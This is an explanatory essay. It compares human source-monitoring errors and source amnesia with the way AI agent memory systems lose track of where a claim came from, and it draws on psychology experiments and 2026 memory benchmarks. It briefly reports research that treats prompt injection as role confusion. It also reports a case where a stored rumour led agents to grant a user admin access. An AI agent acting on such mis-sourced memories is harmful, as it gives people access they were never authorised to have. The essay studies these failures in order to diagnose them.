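# Human source-monitoring errors as a model for provenance loss in AI memory

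## How people and AI agents keep track of where a fact came from

Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for how people judge where a memory came from, such as a newspaper, a friend's remark or a dream. People often misjudge this. They remember a fact but forget who told them, or mistake something they imagined for something they saw. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps and keeps notes for later, make mistakes that look similar. An agent may store a rumour as a fact, or record its own suggestion as the user's decision. Engineers have begun to describe these mistakes in psychologists' terms. If the psychology also applies to agents, engineers can draw on decades of experiments on what makes such errors worse and what reduces them.

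Suppose a woman reads in a supermarket tabloid that a film star has secretly remarried. She doesn't trust the tabloid, so she ignores the story. Months later she remembers the story but not where she read it, and she repeats it to a friend as fact. LibreTexts' *Source Monitoring*, a textbook chapter, describes the same error using a story from the *National Enquirer*, where a reader who forgets the source may also forget to discount the story.

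An agent that decides which employees may open which files can wrongly grant access if its memory system misrecords a remark. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) fed a remark like "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" to mem0, a product that turns conversations into stored facts for agents to use. mem0 stored it as "Alice's clearance is admin". Alice had only a viewer's rights, and agents that relied on the record granted requests above her clearance.

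### Item memory and source memory

Psychologists distinguish item memory, which is memory for the content itself, from source memory, which is memory for where, when, how or from whom one learned it. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* gives the example of a diner who remembers enjoying a dish but not which restaurant served it. The diner has item memory but lacks source memory. The source often matters because, as Kuhlmann, Symeonidou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Remembering and reconstructing episodic context*, knowing who said something helps in judging whether it is credible.

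The standard laboratory test measures memory for an item separately from memory for its source. Participants study items that each come from one of two sources, such as words spoken in one of two voices. Later they are shown the same items mixed with new ones, in a form that favours neither source (in print, for example, if they first heard the words). They judge whether each item is old or new, and name the source of the old ones. *Semantic and episodic processes differently predict false memories in the DRM task* used colours as the sources. Participants memorised 25 words in red and 25 in blue, did a distracting task, then had to tell those 50 words from 50 new ones and recall the colour of each studied word.

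According to the HED Task Catalog's *Source Memory Task*, the usual score is the share of recognised items for which the participant names the right source. Somebody who recognises 40 of the 50 coloured words and names the right colour for 30 of them scores 30/40, or 0.75. This overstates their memory for colour, because tossing a coin would give 0.5. If a person remembers the colour for a share *d* of the recognised words and guesses evenly on the rest, the expected score is *d* + (1 − *d*)/2, so a score of 0.75 corresponds to *d* = 0.5. People rarely guess evenly, though, because they use what they know about the sources. Kuhlmann and colleagues describe statistical models that estimate remembering and guessing separately.

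Someone who names the wrong source may never have stored the right one, or may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it when asked. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, tried to distinguish these cases with 146 participants. After the standard test, they gave a second one that played each word in both speakers' voices, so that participants only had to recognise the right voice. Source memory improved on the second test, most of all when the two speakers sounded alike. Some of the sources that participants seemed to have forgotten were therefore still stored.

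The same distinction is easier to draw for an agent, because anyone with access can read its memory. In storage-side loss, the stored text doesn't contain the source, so no reader can recover it, however capable. A read-out failure occurs when the source is in the stored text but the model answering the question fails to recover it.

People can remember a fact but lose its source. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) argued that people infer a memory's origin from the qualities of what comes to mind, rather than reading it from a tag stored with the memory. They may do this instantly or through careful reasoning. Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, that on this account the same mechanisms produce both right and wrong attributions.

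### The stages of an agent's memory

An agent starts with an advantage because each message in its conversation log has a role tag: system for the operator's instructions, user for the person, assistant for the model's own replies, and tool for output from a search, a database or another program. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, write such a log as H = ⟨(x₁, r₁), …, (xₙ, rₙ)⟩, where each x is a stretch of text and each r is its tag.

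These labels are the start of provenance, the record of where a claim came from and how the system produced it. A role label identifies only the sender of a message, who may be repeating something from another source. If a user repeats office gossip about Alice, the gossip enters the log under the user's label, with nothing to show who told the user. Provenance can therefore be incomplete before the memory system processes the message.

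In the next step, extraction, a model reads the log and writes out the facts worth keeping. The prompts for this step can cause provenance to be lost. One in *What Deserves Memory* (2025) includes the instruction "Each statement should be self-contained and understandable without context", and its sample outputs are bare statements about an employee's career with no speaker attached. The instruction is useful because whoever reads the record later will not have the conversation at hand, but the speaker and the speaker's degree of certainty are part of the missing context. In the notation of Zhan and colleagues, extraction turns H into a set of sentences {m₁, …, mₖ}. The input includes the labels r, but the output has no place for them, so a source survives only if the model happens to write it into the sentence or the system stores it in a separate field.

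Extraction can also add a claim that nobody made. *MemGuard* (2026) has an error category for inferences that a system stores as explicit facts. Its example is the memory "User has anxiety disorder", which goes well beyond the remark it was based on.

Zhan and colleagues measured how often language models lose a claim's source when writing it to memory. They built 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it directly, and in the other it comes only from a source that can't settle the matter, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. Both can end up as the same stored sentence, such as "The user lives in Seattle", and nothing in the memory then distinguishes them. The team ran seven memory-writing prompts on each of seven language models. On average across the 49 combinations, the models left out 74.0% of the weakly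 sourced claims, kept 8.2% with the source, attribution or uncertainty intact, and stored 17.8% as firmer than the source justified. So about two-thirds of the weakly sourced claims that got into memory were stored too firmly. The percentages should be treated as approximate, because a language model sorted the cases and the histories were constructed for the study. The overall pattern is hard to doubt, though, since 48 of the 49 combinations made this error and the exception stored none of the 350 claims.

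After extraction, the system compares each new fact with those it already holds and may merge them. The merging prompt in *What Deserves Memory* treats "User likes coffee" and "The user enjoys coffee" as duplicates, which is reasonable for the content. But if the user said the first and the assistant guessed the second, the merged sentence doesn't show that difference. Sometimes the loss is an ordinary software fault. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system whose merging code rebuilt each record's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including a tag for how the record was generated, which another team relied on. The developers have since required merging to preserve such information, and they test that it does. The design in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) keeps track of sources during merging by having an updated record inherit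 pointers to the sources of both the old record and the new evidence.

The system then stores the text, usually with an embedding, a list of numbers that lets it search by meaning. In Kwon's test, the embedding preserved hedges, wording such as "probably" or "rumour has it" that marks a claim as uncertain or second-hand. A simple linear classifier could tell hedged from flat statements perfectly from the embedding alone. The model had dropped the hedge earlier, when it rewrote the remark. A comparison system that stored every turn of the conversation word for word kept the hedge.

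Whether a system keeps the original conversation matters more at this stage. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a memory test for software-writing agents, includes a reference system that never alters or removes its raw episodes and keeps even "deleted" summaries available for audit. A system that keeps only the summaries cannot recover a source they omit.

When a question arrives, retrieval selects the stored records that seem relevant. It may return a fact but miss a separate record of its source. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026), a reader model answered 93.3% of questions correctly when given exactly the relevant sessions, but only 68.3% when plain similarity search selected the sessions. These scores cover all kinds of questions, not just questions about sources.

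Finally, the reader model turns the retrieved text into an answer or an action. Ding and Wu tested six memory systems on 56 constructed episodes, asking for a fact's current value, its previous value, and its source. Most systems did better on the values than on the source. A psychologist would predict this gap from the distinction between item and source memory, but the score alone does not show whether the record never held the source, the search missed it, or the reader model overlooked it.

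A log of all these steps also would not show whether a memory should be believed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish what influenced an agent's answer from what supports it, and note that a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. A log could show that the record about Alice led to a decision but contain no evidence that Alice was an administrator.

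### Two meanings of consolidation

Engineers often call the rewriting and merging of history "consolidation", a word psychologists already used for the stabilising and reorganising of people's memories over time. Ding and Wu draw on findings that well-rehearsed memories resist later interference and that recalling a settled memory can make it modifiable again for a while. In agents, a model consolidates by writing text. *SEAM* (2026) describes a consolidation agent that went over a community's shared notes on a schedule. In 205 runs it recorded 251 repairs, 27 merges and 297 deliberate decisions to leave something alone.

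Johnson and Mitchell count disrupted consolidation among the causes of poor source monitoring in people, because the features that would have identified the source don't last. In an agent, consolidation can remove the source even when it works as designed, leaving a tidy, self-contained sentence.

The memory discussed so far is stored as text. A language model also has knowledge from training, which is stored in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The reference system in *DreamBench-SWE* trains no new model. It keeps everything it carries from one session to the next in an external store, where a developer can search for a record, add a source field or correct a mistake. A fact in the weights has no separate entry that a developer can inspect in this way. In that respect, trained knowledge is more like human memory, as Johnson and colleagues describe it, than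 a text store is.

### What would make the analogy a close one

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* that agents with flat-text memories suffer from "source-monitoring errors". The phrase describes the outcome well enough, but similar outcomes alone make a weak analogy because different faults can produce the same wrong answer.

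A human error and an agent error are close analogues if the same manipulation produces the same pattern of error in both, by a comparable route, and the same remedy reduces it. The manipulation is the easiest part to arrange. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on a word-pair task with the same materials as an earlier human study. The model was either given the second word of each pair or produced it, and later had to say which. The experiments varied the number of pairs and whether the model got corrective feedback. A design like this lets researchers compare which conditions make errors more frequent in people and models, and which source is more often mistaken for the other, not just whether both make errors.

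It is harder to establish whether people and agents lose the source by a comparable route. A language model has no hippocampus, so "comparable" has to mean that the source information goes missing at a similar stage and that a similar process fills the gap. One practical check is whether the same remedy helps both, since a remedy that works on one route may do nothing on another. The tabloid reader once knew where her story came from, and seeing the paper's front page again might remind her, much as hearing the original voices helped the participants in Symeonidou and Kuhlmann's study. No such reminder can help an agent whose only record reads "Alice's clearance is admin". It would need the original conversation, a second source to consult, or a better record in the first place.

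## Inferring a source from the qualities of a memory

The tabloid reader's memory of the film star's wedding has no label recording where she learned of it, so she has to infer the source from whatever else she remembers. She may recall a garish headline, the queue at the checkout or her own irritation, and conclude that she read the story in the supermarket. If she remembers only the claim, she has very little to go on. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* how people make such judgements, and psychologists call their account the source-monitoring framework. Arnould's thesaurus entry, *source monitoring framework*, lists 16 topics that the framework covers, including cryptomnesia, in which people take somebody else's idea for their own, and the misinformation effect, in which details that people pick up after an event enter their memory of it.

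### The features of a memory

Several kinds of detail in a memory can point to its source. *Monitoring what is real* lists details of place and time, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotional tone, and traces of the person's mental work, such as the effort of reasoning something out. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio.

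These details help only if the person stored them together with the content. In their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell explain that people bind details to content less firmly when their attention is divided or when they focus on their own emotions during an event. Brain scans and studies of patients with amnesia suggest that the hippocampus does much of this binding. Frontal brain damage can cause a different problem, confabulation, in which patients sincerely report things that never happened. This suggests that storing the details and evaluating them are partly separate processes.

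Even well-stored clues can mislead, because memories from different sources differ only on average. Suppose people rate the visual detail of remembered news stories from 0 to 10. Television stories average 6 and radio stories average 4, since listeners form pictures too, and both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who answers "television" whenever the rating is above 5 will attribute about 16% of the stories of each kind to the wrong source. If the averages were closer, at 5.5 and 4.5, the same rule would get about 31% wrong.

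The framework therefore predicts more errors when sources are alike, and *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* reports that accuracy can suffer when sources look alike or have similar meanings. Johnson and Mitchell add that children and older adults have more trouble with source monitoring than college-aged adults, particularly when the sources are similar.

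### Quick and slow judgements

People usually judge the source of a memory instantly, from whatever comes to mind. Psychologists call this a heuristic judgement. A systematic judgement takes longer, because the person searches for more information and reasons about it. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party. The memory seems reliable until one remembers that Frank was out of town that weekend.

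Whether people judge a memory's source quickly or check it carefully depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. Telling a joke to the person who told it to you is only embarrassing, so few people check first. A witness who has to say whether she saw the defendant with a knife or heard about the knife later has good reason to take her time. Time pressure and divided attention make errors more likely because they make checking harder.

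Goals also affect how much evidence a person demands. In the television example, raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 reduces the share of radio stories that the person wrongly attributes to television from 16% to about 2%, but the person then attributes half of the television stories to radio. A stricter cut-off reduces one error but increases the other, so the person needs better clues to reduce both.

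### Guessing from what is plausible

Sometimes the qualities of a memory aren't enough to identify its source, so people guess from what they know about the possible sources. *Source memory for advertisements* describes people who decide that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics, even if they don't remember reading it there.

Wulff (2020), in *The Nature of Knowledge Reliance in Source Guessing*, describes experiments that isolate this kind of guess. Participants studied everyday statements from two speakers, one young and one old. People would expect some of the statements from the young ("I rarely get sick") and others from the old ("I go to church every Sunday"). Each speaker made equal numbers of both kinds, so the content gave no real clue to who had said what. While studying, participants didn't know which speaker was the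 young one. At the test, when they couldn't remember who had made a statement, they chose the speaker whose age fitted it more often than chance.

In one of these experiments, Wulff and Scharf also recorded the path of the mouse cursor as participants chose a speaker. A path that bends towards the other speaker's name suggests that the participant was also considering that answer. Participants with better source memory moved the cursor in straighter lines (the correlation between source memory and bending was −0.36, with a credible interval from −0.58 to −0.09). It remains unclear whether participants who relied more on stereotypes hesitated more over their answers, because the correlation with bending was 0.21 and its credible interval, from −0.10 to 0.46, includes zero.

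People seem to fall back on stereotypes when inferring a source. In *Stereotypes as Source-Monitoring Cues*, participants were more likely to wrongly attribute a behaviour to a person when it fitted the stereotype of that person, but only if the true source was hard to establish and their recollection was impaired. Experience can also displace a stereotype. Wulff reviews evidence that when people notice during study that one speaker makes most statements of a certain kind, they later guess in line with that pattern, even if it contradicts what they would otherwise expect.

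### Separating memory from guessing

In *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, Batchelder and Riefer (1990) developed statistical models to separate source memory from lucky guesses, partly because the scores then in use could mislead researchers. Their models treat each answer as the result of a sequence of hidden steps and assign a probability to each step.

Take only the youthful statements from the experiment above, and call the young speaker A and the old speaker B. The calculation needs five probabilities:

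- *D* is the chance that a participant recognises a studied statement.
- *d* is the chance of remembering who made a recognised statement.
- *a* is the chance of guessing A for a recognised statement whose speaker the participant can't remember.
- *b* is the chance of guessing "old" for a statement that the participant doesn't recognise.
- *g* is the chance of then guessing A.

If A made the statement, the chance that the participant answers "A" is

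P("A" | A item) = *D*[*d* + (1 − *d*)*a*] + (1 − *D*)*bg*.

The first term covers statements that the participant recognises and attributes to A, either from memory or by guessing after forgetting the source. The last term covers unrecognised statements, where the participant has to guess both that the statement is old and that it came from A.

If B made the statement, remembering the speaker leads to the answer "B", so the answer "A" can come only from guessing:

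P("A" | B item) = *D*(1 − *d*)*a* + (1 − *D*)*bg*.

Now let *D* = 0.8, *d* = 0.5, *a* = *g* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.2. This participant remembers the speaker of half the statements they recognise, and otherwise tends to guess the young speaker. For A's statements the formula gives 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.68 + 0.028 = 0.708. For B's it gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.028 = 0.308.

The participant answers "B" to 53.2% of B's statements and "new" to the remaining 16%. Raw accuracy is therefore 70.8% for the young speaker and 53.2% for the old one. Guessing produces the whole difference, since *d* is 0.5 for both speakers. A researcher who looked only at the raw scores might wrongly conclude that people remember a speaker better when the statement fits the speaker's age.

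A participant with no source memory (*d* = 0) could match the higher score, getting 70.8% of A's statements right, by guessing "young" 84.3% of the time if the other numbers stayed the same. But that participant would answer "A" just as often to B's statements, whereas the one in the example does so only 30.8% of the time. Subtracting the second formula from the first removes every guessing term and leaves *Dd*, which here is 0.708 − 0.308 = 0.4.

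We can calculate *D* from the rest of the test. In this version of the model, participants can never recognise that a statement is new, so an "old" answer to a new statement must be a guess. The participant gives that answer to 20% of the new statements, so *b* = 0.2. The participant calls a studied statement "new" only after failing to recognise it and then guessing "new", which happens with probability (1 − *D*)(1 − *b*). Setting this equal to 0.16 gives *D* = 0.8, and so *d* = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The calculation assumes that participants remember both speakers equally well.

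The estimates also depend on how the model handles new items. A 1996 version, which Wulff uses, assumes that participants can recognise that an item is new. If they did so for half of the new statements, the same answers would imply *b* = 0.4, *D* = 0.73 and *d* = 0.55. *Adaptive memory* describes this version as one of the most widely used and best validated models of its kind in cognitive psychology.

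Signal-detection models treat memory as a matter of degree, like the visual detail in the television example, instead of assuming that people either remember a source or don't. *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring* (Batchelder, Riefer and Hu, 1994), a reply to the psychologist Kinchla, defended the earlier model as a good approximation. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* fitted models of both kinds to five experiments and judged both to be valid measuring tools. Estimating guessing at all matters more than which kind of model is used.

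Guessing from a stereotype can even improve accuracy. When both speakers made equally many youthful statements, the participant in the example names the right speaker for 73.8% of the statements they call old, with or without the bias. The bias would raise that score to 79.0% if the young speaker had made three-quarters of the youthful statements, and lower it to 68.6% if the young speaker had made only a quarter. The mix of items in a test can therefore make people's source memory look better or worse.

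People's judgments of their own memory can't replace these estimates. In *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, participants judged what share of the sources they had remembered, separately for expected and unexpected items. To check those judgments, researchers needed a measure of source memory that excluded guesses.

Tests of AI agents need the same precaution. If users made 90% of the claims in a set of conversation logs, a language model could score 90% by attributing every claim to the user. A fairer test would include the same number of claims from each source, add some claims that nobody made, and report the errors for each source separately.

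### Language models and their source tags

The role tags in an agent's conversation log mark who is speaking, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that language models' internal representation of who is speaking depends more on a text's style than on its tag.

This resembles a human error that Johnson and Mitchell describe, giving the wrong weight to a feature. The reasons differ, though, because a language model can read the tag and people have no such label. Style is a fair clue in ordinary conversations, where users and assistants tend to write differently, but it should not outweigh a reliable record of who wrote the message.

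When a stored record such as "The user lives in Seattle" has lost its source tag, *d* in Batchelder and Riefer's model is zero for every reader, so every reader has to guess the source. The wording favours guessing the user, because a sentence about the user sounds like something the user said.

### Knowing a source and using it

Suppose the record about Alice did include its source, as in "Alice's clearance is admin (source: office gossip)". An agent might correctly name the source when asked and still grant Alice access. Naming a source and taking it into account are different abilities, which *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measured separately in 13 language models.

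The researchers wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree. In one, the sources disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The scenario includes each source's record on eight earlier reports that someone later verified. One source was right seven times and the other four. The researchers asked the language model which source had the better record. In a separate request, where the model couldn't see its earlier answer, they asked which location the evidence supported better.

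Then they exchanged the two records and left everything else in the scenario the same. If a model relies on the records, its choice should move to the other cabinet. The researchers measured the shift as

Δ = P(B | B's source has the better record) − P(B | A's source has the better record),

where A and B are the two possible answers. A shift of 100 percentage points means that the model always sided with the source that had the better record. A shift of 0 means that exchanging the records made no overall difference.

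The eight models that recognised the better source almost perfectly differed enormously in how far their choices moved. These results come from the 300 most closely matched scenarios:

| Language model | Correctly named the source with the better record | Shift in choices after the exchange |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 points |
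| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |

The other five models, all smaller, named the better source between 0% and 87% of the time, so they may have failed to use the records because they didn't understand them. That doesn't explain the larger models' failures. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which a model correctly named the better source both before and after the exchange, the shift was still 6.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7.

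Some of the larger models were less accurate about the sources' records than their scores suggest. When two sources had equally good records, Qwen3.5-27B never identified them as equal, and in a follow-up test it gave both sources' exact numbers correctly only 54.5% of the time. But such errors can't explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3. The two models were almost equally accurate when asked how many of a source's eight reports had been right (94.8% and 94.6%), yet their choices moved by 6.3 and 73.0 points, respectively.

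Models that neglected the records responded to other features of the scenarios. Another part of the benchmark varied the order of the reports. Qwen3.5-27B's choices moved by 43.7 points towards the report that came later in the text, although the order was unrelated to which report was true. GPT-6 Sol's moved by only 0.2 points. GPT-5.4 barely reacted to the sources' records but responded strongly to whether reports rested on independent evidence.

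A small shift after the exchange isn't necessarily a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues don't define a correct answer for these choices. Suppose nothing else favours either cabinet and past accuracy is a fair guide. The odds that the source with the better record is right are then (7/8 × 4/8)/(1/8 × 4/8), or 7 to 1. Exchanging the records reverses those odds, so the answer should change.

But the scenarios also include a trusted record of where the binder was earlier in the day. A reader who thought the odds were better than 7 to 1 that nobody had moved it would give the same answer before and after the exchange. The question also forces a choice between two answers, so a model could become much less confident without changing its answer. The results therefore don't prove that Qwen3.8-27B reasoned badly. They do show that models can read the same records and identify the better one equally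 well, yet differ in how much it affects their choice, from no visible effect to determining it entirely.

Asking which source has the better record points the model to the relevant facts and only requires it to compare two numbers, whereas when asked where the binder is, the model has to identify that the records matter and weigh them against everything else in the scenario. A reminder can help, since restating the facts just before the question made two of the Qwen models rely more on the records.

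The second ability is the one that matters for an agent that controls access to files. Of the 300 scenarios, 24 were about permissions. In those, GPT-5.4's choices showed no overall shift when the researchers exchanged the records, while Grok 4.3's shifted by 79.2 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 100. These samples are small, and the models were given all the information, so they didn't have to retrieve it from a memory store. An agent that must first find the source in its memory could also fail at that step.

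### A partial match

The human framework describes an agent's position well when a stored claim has lost its source. Like a person who remembers a fact but not where they learned it, the agent can only judge from the claim's content and wording where it probably came from. The framework fits less well when the source tag is still there. People and language models can both be swayed by how a claim sounds, but people often have no better evidence, while the model is overlooking the tag.

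The framework does less to explain why a language model identifies the better source and then ignores it. Batchelder and Riefer's probabilities describe whether someone names the right source, but not how much the source then affects a decision. An agent could therefore score perfectly on source memory and still trust gossip as much as a personnel file.

A stronger test of the analogy would make the sources more alike, which reliably makes it harder for people to tell them apart. Researchers could give an agent equal numbers of claims from a user and an assistant, write them in similar or contrasting styles, and later ask who made each one. If *d* were lower for similar styles, even with the tags still in the stored records, the agent would be inferring sources much as people do. If *d* stayed the same and only the guesses changed, the resemblance would be superficial.

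## Facts kept after their source is lost

Besides confusing similar sources, people can forget a source entirely and still state the fact correctly. Psychologists call this source amnesia. The tabloid reader would have it if, a year later, she knew that the film star had remarried but did not remember reading about it.

### Source amnesia in the laboratory

The term "source amnesia" comes from research on hypnosis. In 1966 Evans and Thorn distinguished it from recall amnesia, another kind of amnesia after hypnosis. To produce source amnesia, a hypnotist teaches people obscure facts during hypnosis and asks about them afterward. Some people answer correctly but don't know that they learned the answer under hypnosis, and they offer an ordinary explanation, such as having read it somewhere. Amnesia after hypnosis occurs mainly in highly hypnotisable people. The hypnotist can cancel it with a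 suggestion, so the memory must still exist and the difficulty must lie in retrieving it.

Doctors had seen something similar in patients with brain disorders. *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) recounts a case that the psychologist Édouard Claparède described in 1911. Claparède read a story to a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder associated with alcoholism. A few minutes later she could sometimes recall details of the story, but she denied that anyone had read it to her and thought the details had crossed her mind by chance.

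Such cases don't show whether these patients forget sources differently from everyone else. A healthy person who can't remember which of two coworkers told them some news usually still knows that it was a coworker. Schacter and colleagues called this source forgetting. They used "source amnesia" only for people who recalled a fact from the experiment but didn't know that they had learned it there. Earlier studies could not compare the two errors. Healthy participants had to choose between the sources in the experiment, so they couldn't name an outside one. The clinical studies used only one source, so patients couldn't confuse two sources within the experiment.

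The team therefore used two experimenters, who sat at opposite ends of a table, and a set of invented facts that nobody could have learned elsewhere, such as "Bob Hope's father was a fireman". Eight patients with severe memory disorders took part. One of the experimenters asked a question and supplied the answer, and the patient heard the same question again after one or four others. Patients who answered correctly the second time had to say how they knew the answer.

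The experimenters included some questions with well-known answers, such as what Al Capone did for a living, so that "school" or "the newspapers" would sometimes be a sensible source to name. The patients gave sensible sources for all of these questions, which suggests that they understood what they were being asked. If a patient guessed an invented fact the first time, the experimenters substituted a different answer.

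The patients recalled 30% of the invented facts. For 39% of those, they didn't know that one of the experimenters had told them. In 70% of these cases, they said they had guessed the answer or worked it out. Less often, they made up a source. One woman correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats but said she had read it in a newspaper.

Perhaps anyone with a weak memory of an event would do the same. To check, the researchers taught 54 invented facts to 24 students and tested half of them after 20 minutes and the other half after a week. By then the students' recall had dropped to the patients' level:

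| Group | Facts recalled | Named the right experimenter | Named the wrong experimenter | Named neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Students after 20 minutes | 55% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Students after a week | 31% | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| Patients after seconds or minutes | 30% | 37% | 24% | 39% |

The last three columns are shares of the facts that each group recalled. After a week, the students confused the two experimenters three times as often as after 20 minutes, but they nearly always knew that one of the two had told them. The patients failed to connect a fact with the experiment more than six times as often as students who recalled equally few facts. Age alone is unlikely to explain this difference. The students were much younger than the patients, whose average age was 55, but four people with normal memories, similar to the patients in age and intelligence, scored above 90% for both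 facts and sources on the patients' version of the task.

Some of the students' right answers were lucky guesses. If they guessed evenly between the two experimenters, lucky guesses were as common as wrong answers, and subtracting them leaves 85 − 12 = 73% after 20 minutes and 58 − 36 = 22% after a week. Recall of the facts was 44% lower after a week, while memory for the speaker of a recalled fact was 70% lower.

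### Damage to the frontal lobes

The patients differed greatly. One failed to connect just 6% of the recalled facts with the experiment, while another failed to connect any of them. Patients who did badly on two tests sensitive to frontal lobe damage, sorting cards and listing words, tended to make more of these errors (correlation 0.74). Scores on these tests did not reliably correlate with how many facts the patients recalled. These results are only suggestive, because the study had eight patients and the researchers had not planned this analysis. But they fit other evidence reviewed in *Memory, amnesia, and frontal lobe dysfunction* (Schacter, 1987). Frontal damage alone doesn't ordinarily cause amnesia, but amnesic patients with signs of frontal damage perform differently on memory tests from those without.

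Schacter and colleagues also tested four patients who did as badly at card sorting but had no severe memory disorder. None of them attributed a recalled fact to an outside source, so the researchers concluded that frequent source amnesia requires severe memory impairment as well. The evidence for this is thin because the four patients recalled only 17% of 24 facts each, or about 16 facts in total. If their true error rate had been one in six, they would still have had about a 5% chance of making no errors.

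Shimamura and Squire (1987) examined memory for facts and memory for their sources together in *A neuropsychological study of fact memory and source amnesia*. In 1989, they and Janowsky studied patients with frontal lobe damage. These patients recalled facts normally but made significantly more source errors than healthy people, in some tests only five minutes after learning. They often said they had read the fact somewhere or seen it on television, and rarely that they had learned it in the experiment. Source memory can evidently fail while memory for facts stays intact, so the two must depend on partly different processes.

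### Why content outlasts context

Healthy people also keep many facts without their sources. One explanation is that memories of particular events gradually turn into general knowledge. In *Memory, Amnesia, and the Episodic/Semantic Distinction*, Schacter and Tulving (1982) discuss the difference between episodic memory (memory for events in one's own past) and semantic memory (general knowledge with no time or place attached). Few people remember who first told them that George Washington was the first US president, because they have come across the fact in so many lessons, books and films that no single occasion stands out.

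Complementary learning systems theory proposes that the brain quickly stores individual episodes, and a slower process extracts what many episodes have in common. On this account, the fact about Washington outlasts its sources because it was the same every time, while the teacher, the book and the film appeared only once each.

Fuzzy-trace theory, which Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed, offers another explanation. It proposes that people store two records of an event at the same time. The verbatim record holds exact words and surface details, such as a speaker's voice, and the gist record holds the meaning. The verbatim record fades faster. The tabloid reader's gist record holds that the star has remarried, and her verbatim record holds the headline's wording and the look of the page. Once the verbatim record has faded, she has lost most of the clues to where the story came from.

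If people forget sources even moderately faster than facts, they soon can't say where they learned most of what they remember. Suppose a person forgets half of their facts every four weeks and, among the facts they still remember, forgets half of the remaining sources every week. After four weeks they still know 50% of the facts, but remember the source of only one-sixteenth of those, or about 6%.

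The two explanations make different predictions about facts heard only once. If sources disappear because the brain merges many occasions, a person should remember the source of such a fact for about as long as the fact itself. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the source will fade sooner. The students in the experiment heard each fact once, and a week later they had forgotten the speaker far more often than the fact, which favours fuzzy-trace theory in this case. Merging may still explain facts like the one about Washington. Neither explanation accounts for the patients, who within minutes no longer connected the facts with the experiment. Schacter and colleagues suggested that such patients may lack the mental resources to store a fact and its context together, or may have trouble placing events in time.

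### Facts without sources in agent memory

An agent's memory can also hold a fact without its source, even though text in a database doesn't fade. Ding and Wu measured this with a test they named MEMPROBE. It has 56 episodes, each a series of about 22 constructed sessions. An early session establishes a fact, such as the owner of a project. A later one might contain a confirmed handover to someone else, or only a mention that a colleague is helping. The memory system processes the sessions in order, and a reader model then answers questions using whatever the system retrieves.

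The table compares how often the reader model could recover a fact's earlier value with how often it could answer questions about sources, such as who or what introduced a value and whether a competing claim was ever accepted. In the last row, the same reader model had the entire conversation.

| System | Earlier value correct | Source questions correct | Source missing from the retrieved text | Source present but the reader missed it |
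|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 100% | 64.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Cognee | 96% | 64.5% | 1 | 9 |
| LangMem | 68% | 46.8% | 10 | 9 |
| Graphiti | 96% | 41.9% | 11 | 8 |
| MemoryOS | 89% | 33.9% | 13 | 9 |
| Mem0 | 71% | 17.7% | 20 | 7 |
| Full conversation | 100% | 66.1% | – | – |

Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of dated relationships, comes closest to source amnesia. It kept nearly all the earlier values, but the reader could answer fewer than half of the source questions. The gap between values kept and source questions answered is about the same size for MemoryOS and Mem0, though both also lost more values. LangMem lost the most values and has a much smaller gap, so its losses look more like general forgetting.

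The last two columns of numbers come from Ding and Wu's own inspection of wrong answers to questions that asked directly for a source. They found 6 to 9 read-out failures per system, while the number of cases they classed as storage-side losses ranged from 1 to 20. All the systems used the same reader model, so they differed mainly in what they gave it to read.

A test with a second reader model supports this. When Ding and Wu gave the same stored memories to Qwen3-32B, a weaker reader, A-MEM's accuracy across all question types fell from 88.4% to 72.8%, while Mem0's stayed at 41.5%. A-MEM's fuller records gave a weaker reader more to misunderstand. Mem0's records had apparently lost so much that a better reader made little difference.

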